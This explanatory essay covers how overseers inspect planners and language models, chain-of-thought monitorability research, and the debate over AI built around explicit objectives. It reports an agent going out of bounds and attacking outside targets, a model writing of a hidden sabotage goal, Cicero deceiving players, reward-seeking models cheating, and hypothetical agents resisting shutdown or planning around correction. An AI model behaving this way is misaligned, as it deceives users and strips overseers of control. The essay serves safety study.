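AlphaZero's search tree consists of real positions, so an overseer can save it, set up any position on a board and ask a strong player or another engine to evaluate it. The tree also records how often the search visited each move and the value it assigned. If the program rates a lost position as a 99% win, the overseer knows the fault is in the value head. The overseer can't tell from the tree how the value head reached its number. Finding that out takes the kind of work researchers have done on Leela's network.

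MuZero's tree contains hidden states instead of positions. Jinke He and colleagues cite earlier work in which the states predicted by MuZero's dynamics function diverged considerably from the real ones, since its training doesn't require them to match. Each branch still has an action attached, so an overseer with a copy of the game can play those actions, give MuZero the resulting position, and compare its new value estimate with the one in the tree. A large gap suggests that the estimate in the tree was for a future that would not happen.

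This check has limits. Deep in its search tree, MuZero may try an illegal sequence of moves, which can't be replayed in a real game. In a game with chance, the same actions may lead to several positions. Even when the replay works, it shows the overseer the real position, which may contain details that MuZero's hidden state left out.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, so an overseer can read it without special tools. This text resembles a search tree, but AlphaZero is designed to use its tree to choose a move, while researchers have to test how much a language model's written reasoning affects its actions. In AISI's exercises, Astra's reasoning considered what was in bounds in every run in a subset, yet Astra still often went out of bounds.

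*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways written reasoning can mislead. No single test catches all three. First, the reasoning may justify an answer the model had already reached. Researchers can test for this by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning admits its influence. Second, the model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more words, whatever the words mean. To test for this, researchers can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse. Third, the exact wording may carry information an ordinary reader would miss, which researchers can test for by rewording the reasoning.

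There are also two things to measure, which *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out.

- *Faithfulness* means that the reasoning accurately describes the computation. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they give a second model the reasoning and answer for one question, and ask it to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question. Faithful reasoning should improve the prediction.
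- *Monitorability* means that a reader can detect something specific. Researchers make a change that affects the model's answer, and a monitor, usually another model, has to detect the influence from the reasoning alone.

A common score for monitors is the share of real cases they catch multiplied by the share of innocent cases they clear. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

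Early results with reasoning models were fairly encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training. The experiment tested only one kind of hint, and other work summarised in the paper found that faithfulness depends on the model and the task.

Reasoning that affects a model's answer can still mislead an overseer who reads all of it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models look for security flaws in code. Removing one direction from a model's activations changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is modest evidence that the reasoning step linked to that direction affected the answer. A jury of three AI models,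 given the code, the reasoning, the answer and the correct solution, graded only 42% of the analyses correctly, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, the jury accepted an analysis that explained a flaw with a plausible but mistaken account of how a programming language marks the end of a string.

In the other experiment, a monitor correctly identified when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the result isn't evidence that the written reasoning helped the monitor.

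Overseers can learn less from the written reasoning of the newest large models than from that of earlier ones. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on tasks where neither was told to hide anything. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better than monitors that saw only actions, but at most lengths of reasoning, Astra's was less informative than Sol's. Most of the difference arose because Astra tended to write less, and sometimes nothing. In a few environments, the difference remained even when the reasoning was equally long. On some health questions, for example, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers sometimes acknowledged such influences more openly than Sol's did.

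Astra can also do far more without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. More of its work therefore happens in the activations, which an overseer would need probes or similar tools to inspect.

Davies and Bearman found that Google DeepMind also considers its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remains legible. In its audits, Anthropic regularly finds some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more capable models. The companies' results are hard to compare because they use different tests. None of the three publishes everything Davies and Bearman think outsiders need.

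Written reasoning is most useful to an overseer when it contains something alarming and specific that they can check. One model in Anthropic's sabotage audit wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage the company, and its actions confirmed this. Claude Opus 4's remark about making paperclips was just as explicit, but it was probably a line from a familiar story. Reasoning that contains nothing alarming is weaker evidence, especially if it is short.

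### Correcting a goal afterwards

If a language-model agent does something unwanted, the quickest correction is a sentence in its prompt. In AISI's exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't say whether the internet was out of bounds. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. But a prompt edit has to reach every copy of the agent, and it may fail in the middle of a task if the agent has a long record of doing the opposite.

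An overseer with access to the activations can also steer the model toward a better persona, though this risks side effects. Changing the weights has a longer-lasting effect, but it may not be the one the overseer intended. Højmark and colleagues point out that penalising a reward-seeking model for a bad action may teach it only that graders dislike that action in that setting. They cite preliminary evidence that safety training carried over less well to new situations when a model was more aware of its graders.

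Retraining MuZero is more predictable than retraining a language model because MuZero has no representation of a grader that training could change, but it takes more work than editing a prompt. Afterwards, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same saved positions and compare their moves, predicted values and visit counts.

Repeating an old test on a corrected language model is less informative, because the correction may have taught the model to recognize that test. OpenAI built several of its tests for Astra only after training had finished. An overseer who retrains a model because it failed a test likewise needs to build new tests after the retraining.

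## Would AI with an explicit objective be safer?

Audits and retraining deal with a goal that nobody wrote directly into the finished system. Some researchers would rather build AI around an explicitly written goal. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build such systems, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. *Era of Experience* (2026) puts the company's first funding round at around $1 billion. Both men expect powerful AI to plan ahead toward an objective, as MuZero does. They disagree about who should set the objective and whether it should change, and their critics doubt that either approach is safe.

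### LeCun's case

LeCun thinks language models are unsafe because nothing in them is built to pursue an outcome. In a post quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he complains that they "merely emulate the humans who produced the text they've been trained on". At Brown in April 2026, he added that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions, and that acting without this ability is bad and possibly dangerous.

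*Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a Harvard lecture, also makes a mathematical argument. If each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1%, a 100-token answer would be right 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer almost never. But the formula assumes that errors can't be corrected, and a model that writes out its reasoning can find and correct a mistake. Language models now write long proofs that pass a computer's check, so this part of the case is less convincing than it was in 2024.

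The argument about control doesn't depend on that formula. LeCun wants systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and proposes the following planner.

1. A perception module turns what the sensors record into a representation of the current state of the world.
2. A world model predicts the states that would follow from an imagined sequence of actions.
3. A task cost measures how far the last predicted state is from the goal. Guardrail costs penalise unsafe states anywhere along the way.
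4. The planner looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

In LeCun's design, an owner could change the task cost for each job, but nobody could change the guardrails. His examples of guardrails in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* include submission to humans, empathy, and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun argues that, because of how it is built, such a system "must" fulfil its goal and "must" respect the guardrails. Prompting a language model doesn't guarantee this, since the model may not follow the instruction.

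### Robots that take a photograph as a goal

Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's colleagues released in 2025, is a partial test of this design on real robot arms. Its goal is a photograph of how the scene should look. The planner imagines many short sequences of arm movements and scores each one with

cost = ‖predicted representation − representation of the photograph‖

where the bars mean the total difference between two lists of numbers. The arm makes the first movement of the best sequence, then plans again. In tests, the arm always succeeded in reaching a position, but handling objects was harder.

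| Task | Success with a cup | Success with a box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp it | 65% | 25% |
| Move it while holding it | 75% | 75% |
| Pick it up and place it elsewhere | 80% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2's robot arm takes its goal from a photograph, so anyone can look at the goal, swap it for another and expect the arm to aim for the new scene. A trained MuZero can't switch goals that easily, because its value head still predicts the old rewards. V-JEPA 2 has no value head to retrain, but this means it has to search all the way to the goal. For the pick-and-place task, the researchers supplied photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final scene, so people did some of the planning. The objective also had no guardrail terms, which leaves the safety half of LeCun's proposal untested.

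Everything then depends on the world model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set out what an accurate one would have to do. Let *f* be the real change that an action *a* makes to a state *s*, let *r* turn a state into the model's representation, and let *f̂* be the model's own prediction. The model is faithful if

*f̂*(*r*(*s*), *a*) = *r*(*f*(*s*, *a*))

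and if no two different states get the same representation. In other words, predicting and then looking must agree. The second condition is stricter than anything in MuZero's training, which allows the hidden state to drop whatever doesn't affect the reward. A model that keeps the whole state can serve goals that nobody thought of during training.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of world model on three simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and none modeled the tasks faithfully. When the models worked from images, their predictions for the pole drifted from the truth within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Their representations captured positions well but speeds less well. Two of the three, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, still earned high rewards, perhaps because their policy and value networks made up for the bad predictions. The third, LeWM, belongs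 to the same family as V-JEPA 2 and learns without rewards. Its planner relied only on the model's predictions, which weren't good enough for the tasks.

These failures suggest that, at least for now, the design that makes a goal easiest to replace also has the least protection against errors in its world model. They don't show that better world models are impossible.

### A guardrail sees only predicted states

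Suppose a robot can fetch a cup by a short route, which takes 4 seconds, or a long one, which takes 9. Its task cost is the time in seconds, and its guardrail cost is 100 times the predicted chance of hitting someone. The long route is safe, so its total cost is 9. The true chance of a collision on the short route is 20%, so its total cost should be 4 + 20 = 24, and the robot should take the long route. But if the world model predicts a 2% chance, the short route's total cost is 4 + 2 = 6, and the robot takes it, even though the guardrail is unchanged and the planner has minimised the cost as designed.

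Considering more plans can make this worse. If the model mislabels one unsafe plan in 200 as safe, the chance that at least one gets mislabeled rises from 0.5% when the planner considers a single unsafe plan to about 99% when it considers 1,000, assuming the errors are independent. If unsafe plans tend to be quicker, the planner will probably choose a mislabeled one.

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning planners of this kind, made a similar objection to LeCun's 2022 paper on the design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun had suggested that a fixed "intrinsic cost" could include social drives, such as taking pleasure in human joy. Byrnes imagines turning this into code by having people label video frames for signs of joy, praise and pain, then training a network on the labels and freezing it. An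 AI that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin might score very well, because they seem happy and keep thanking it.

Even with its weights frozen, the network can be wrong about scenes unlike the labelled ones. LeCun's design also includes a trainable critic that predicts future costs, much like MuZero's value head, and it too has to score plans unlike those it was trained on. A planner that searches for low-cost plans will in effect search for plans that either component wrongly scores as low-cost. So a design presented as having one explicit objective would keep its goal in both a fixed cost and a learned forecast of that cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a further module, the configurator, which adjusts the cost for each task.

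Byrnes also argues that harmless-sounding drives can lead to conflict. LeCun's paper lists hunger, pain and curiosity as possible parts of the cost. A robot that avoids "hunger" by keeping its battery charged has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to charge it. Byrnes thinks removing those three drives wouldn't be enough, because almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to stay in control of its situation. LeCun would presumably add a guardrail against resisting people, but someone would then have to write a function that recognises resistance in a predicted state.

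### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI has relied too heavily on human judgement, and they don't ask anyone to write the right objective in advance. If an expert scores a cake recipe before anyone bakes it, an agent can't discover a good recipe that the expert underrates. If people instead eat the cake and report whether they liked it, the reward reflects how the cake turned out. Silver and Sutton call such signals "grounded" rewards.

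They also think imitation limits what an AI can learn. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem as the work of spirits, and would have needed to test its ideas against the world to do better.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives the example of a user who asks for help getting fit. A neural network would turn that request into a reward based on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The network would adjust over time in response to the user's satisfaction, so the agent would maximise measured signals while people's feedback determined which signals counted. If a factory agent started making too many paperclips, its reward could change in response to signs of human concern "before paperclip production consumes all of the Earth's resources". The paper compares this to the way people revise the targets they set for each other when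 somebody games them.

They point to two other safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour, and real-world trials take time, which may slow any rapid self-improvement. They also concede that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, that agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

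### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably be more like MuZero than like today's language models, but thinks this is bad news. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that Silver and Sutton's plan would produce an AI with "callous indifference" to whether humans live or die.

The argument depends on what each kind of system learns from watching people. If you see a man join a queue and come away with ice cream, you learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but you won't want to queue unless you already want ice cream or want to be like him. Likewise, a planner trained on rewards learns facts about people without acquiring their aims. In pretraining, however, when a language model sees that the next letter in a text is "a", it becomes more likely to produce "a" itself, so it picks up people's habits directly, including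 kindness. Byrnes therefore thinks that a language model's friendliness is some evidence that it isn't hiding ruthless aims, while the same friendliness from a reward-trained planner would be almost no evidence.

LeCun and Byrnes draw opposite conclusions from the fact that language models copy people, and there is evidence for both. Lu and colleagues found that fine-tuning seems to build the Assistant largely from helpful characters learned in pretraining, as Byrnes would expect. But pretraining text also contains villains, and the decency a model learns from people can change with further training. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of insecure code was enough to make it give malicious answers.

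Byrnes then describes ways the agent could exploit the fitness reward, such as attaching the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or forcing the user to exercise and preventing them from switching the agent off. If the reward counts signs of happiness, the agent could produce those signs by force. Byrnes adds that letting feedback choose among 100 different signals doesn't help if maximising any mixture of them is dangerous.

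A planner may also judge plans by its learned value function, which can differ from its reward. Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug because they foresee addiction, although taking it would feel good. Some people even take medicine that blocks the pleasure, changing their own reward to fit their values. Most of us approve of this, but a programmer who relied on the reward to control an AI would not want the AI to do the same.

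The same example suggests an answer to Byrnes. If a young agent is too weak to coerce anyone without being corrected, it may learn to value plans that don't involve coercion, and keep that value after it becomes powerful. Byrnes accepts that what an agent generalises from its early rewards matters a lot, but sees no reason to expect the result to be good. The experiments on game agents show that agents learn stand-ins for a reward, and that some exploit a faulty reward when they can, but they don't settle this disagreement. None of the experiments tested an agent capable of deceiving its users, so Byrnes's near-certainty about deception rests on argument. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists and is trying to find one, but says nobody has one yet.

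### Does MuZero have a utility function module?

Much of this dispute assumes that a planner has an identifiable part that ranks outcomes, often called its utility function. In an online exchange about AI risk, one participant doubted that anyone knew how to build an agent with such a part. The other described an AI that makes diamonds in a simulated world, using a learned world model, a planning engine and a hand-written function that counts diamonds. Because that function isn't learned, mistakes in the other parts should make the AI worse at getting diamonds without changing its goal.

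The doubter replied that in a system like MuZero the nearest thing to a utility function is a learned prediction of diamonds. That prediction is good in the situations the system trained on, but a strong enough search will go outside them. The other side answered that people plan with imperfect models all the time and still steer toward what they want.

The two sides are describing different machines. The diamond-maker resembles a version of AlphaZero that can search to the end of every game, so the hand-written rules determine every choice. MuZero has no hand-written utility function when it plays. KataGo supports the view that mistakes elsewhere leave a goal intact, since it still plays to win when it misjudges a ring attack. The CoinRun agent fits the doubter's account, since it learned to head for the wall rather than the coin.

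Even with a hand-written objective function, errors in an agent's world model can pull it toward the wrong thing if the search selects for those errors. For example, if an AI is meant to collect diamonds but its world model classifies pieces of glass as diamonds, the planner may put all its effort into collecting glass. An observer would find it hard to tell whether the AI wanted diamonds and misidentified them or wanted glass.

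### Bengio's prediction without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, proposes building AI without a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he wrote with colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would produce theories that explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system wouldn't choose actions to bring about an outcome. It would also treat a sentence as something a person wrote for some reason, rather than assuming it is true or copying it.

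The Scientist AI could still make agents safer by estimating the probability of harm before an agent acts. Ordinary software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. The estimate would be an average over theories, which matters when they disagree. Suppose three theories explain the data equally well. Two give an action no chance of causing harm, and the third gives it a 30% chance. The average is 10%, so a 1% limit would block the action. A system that relied on only one of the first two theories would allow it.

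LeCun rejects the premise, arguing that no system can do anything useful without an objective. That seems too strong for a question-answering system, since a weather forecast is useful but isn't meant to change the weather. The Breakout simulator described earlier shows on a small scale that a network can track a score without having a goal of raising it.

A harder problem is that predictions are easy to turn into plans. Anyone could ask the Scientist AI which of 1,000 actions is most likely to make a company rich, then carry out the top answer. The person or system asking would then be the planner, with the Scientist AI as its world model. Bengio's proposal makes the goal visible and separate from the predictor, but somebody still has to keep them apart. Large predictors may also not stay neutral by themselves. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin flip, it favoured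 the result the Assistant would have preferred. Claude had been fine-tuned as an assistant, so this doesn't test Bengio's design, but it shows why someone would have to check a predictor's answers for bias toward particular outcomes.

### Cicero's honest intentions

Some systems already combine a planner with a language model. Meta's Cicero (2022) plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate privately and then move at the same time. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

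Cicero's planner looked for moves that had a high expected score but stayed close to how people play, a trade-off similar to the one in RLHF. It then passed the language model an intent, which consisted of the moves Cicero planned to make and the moves it was trying to get the other player to make. The language model turned this intent into a message. The goal of winning was therefore in the planner, and the language model got a new, readable instruction for every message.

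Meta's researchers gave the language model the moves that Cicero intended to play, so that its messages would match its plans when it sent them. This removed one source of lies, because the planner never chose a false intent to mislead someone. But another filter blocked messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, such as one that revealed an attack, so Cicero could still withhold its plans. It could also promise support and then change its plan the next turn, and the planner's score did not reward keeping a promise for its own sake.

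Cicero's messages could deceive people in other ways too. In a 2024 review of AI deception, Peter Park and colleagues described a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England through the North Sea, then told England it would help defend the North Sea. They argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it made the arrangement with Germany first. In another game, Cicero's computer went down for ten minutes, and it later said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This lie had little to do with winning. It sounds like something a human player would write, and the language model had learned from human players.

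The intent gave an overseer a useful record of the agent's planned moves, but of nothing else. Whether the agent was honest about other things depended on the language model, and whether it stayed honest over time depended on the planner.

### AlphaProof and the advantage of an exact checker

DeepMind's AlphaProof combines the two designs more closely. It proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Silver and Sutton report that it started from around 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with the proof checker. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and together with a separate geometry program it reached silver-medal standard.

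AlphaProof's network proposes the next proof step and estimates how much work remains, and a search based on AlphaZero's tries out possible steps. The goal at run time is the statement to be proved, written in Lean. Anyone who knows Lean can read it, and replacing it makes AlphaProof try to prove something else, with no change to the weights. A bad estimate of the remaining work may waste hours of searching, but it can't make Lean's checker accept an invalid proof.

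AlphaProof comes closer than any other system described here to LeCun's promise that a system must satisfy its objective. This works because the checker checks the finished proof, not a prediction of it, and because a failed attempt harms no one. A robot can't check exactly whether it will collide with something before it moves. Even in mathematics, someone has to translate the problem correctly. If the translation omits a condition, AlphaProof may produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

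### Language models with a learned judge

Most tasks have no exact checker, so developers use a learned one. In the simplest version, a language model writes several drafts and a second network picks the one it scores highest. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun calls this "a very primitive form" of search. The second network works as a run-time objective that an engineer can replace, but it can choose only among drafts that the language model's weights and prompt make likely. It can also pick a bad draft because it scores that draft too highly, and this becomes more likely as the number of drafts grows.

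Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, went further and put a small Qwen language model inside a planner descended from MuZero, which played text adventure games. The language model reads the recent history of the game, writes a neutral description of the situation and gives each possible action a probability. At the root of the search tree, the planner uses the mixture

*P*(*a*) = 0.5 × planner's own prior + 0.5 × language model's probability

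Suppose the planner's policy head gives "light the lamp" a probability of 0.02, but the language model gives it 0.8 because people in dark cellars need light. The mixture is 0.41, so the search will examine a move it might otherwise have ignored. The language model is not used below the root, because the states there are blocks of numbers rather than text.

The learned reward and value heads then evaluate the results. In four games, this combination reached high scores sooner or finished with higher scores than the same planner without a language model. In the one game where Xiong and colleagues compared the combination with a language model choosing moves alone, the language model got stuck at low scores.

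At first the goal is in the reward and value heads, as in MuZero, and the language model contributes only common sense. But the researchers also used the planner's values to train the language model, making 200 updates to it after every 2,000 to the planner. These updates raised the probability of actions that turned out better than the value head had predicted, so the game's score gradually shapes the language model's weights too. An engineer who later wanted a different goal would have to retrain both the planner and the language model. Adding an instruction to the language model's prompt should change which moves the search tries first, but the old value head would still evaluate them.

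In *Represented but Not Used*, a probe served as the judge and steered a language model toward better actions.

| System | What the language model does | Where the goal is |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Writes messages | The planner's expected score, with an intent in the input for each message |
| AlphaProof | Proposes proof steps | The theorem someone enters, which the checker enforces |
| Several drafts and a judge | Writes the drafts | The judge, along with the language model's prompt and weights |
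| PriorZero | Suggests moves to examine | The reward and value heads, then partly the language model's weights |
| Probe and steering | Chooses actions | The probe, along with the language model's prompt and weights |

### Where the sides really part

None of these researchers defends leaving an AI's aims to chance, and Byrnes and LeCun agree that future AI will plan with a world model. One disagreement is whether anyone can write an objective that stays safe under strong optimisation. LeCun expects many simple guardrails to be enough, while Byrnes expects a planner to find the gaps between them. The Crafter agent that walked into lava shows that a small omission can matter even in a toy world. AlphaProof shows that an explicit objective can work when a program can check the finished product exactly. LeCun's proposal needs evidence from the many cases between these two, such as a planner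 that keeps to its guardrails while other people search for situations that defeat them.

They also disagree about how far to trust what language models inherit from people. Byrnes expected this inheritance to weaken as reinforcement learning made up more of their training, and the o3 checkpoints, which became more reward-seeking during training, fit that expectation. Byrnes also predicted in 2025 that AI companies would soon correct the dishonesty of models like o3 without new ideas. That has only partly held up. In Gray Swan's tests, some current models rarely cheated while others cheated in most runs, so companies can apparently reduce the problem a great deal, though not all have.

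Silver and Sutton's case depends on people being able to keep correcting an agent as it becomes more capable. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop, in which developers train an agent, see it do something wrong, switch it off and change the reward. The loop works today, and Byrnes expects it to keep working until an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. Everitt and colleagues' rock-collecting planner does this in a toy example, and they also suggest a planning method that removes the incentive. Researchers could start testing whether that method would still work in a large system, with a learned world model and a reward that its users keep adjusting, before such agents are capable enough to make the test dangerous.
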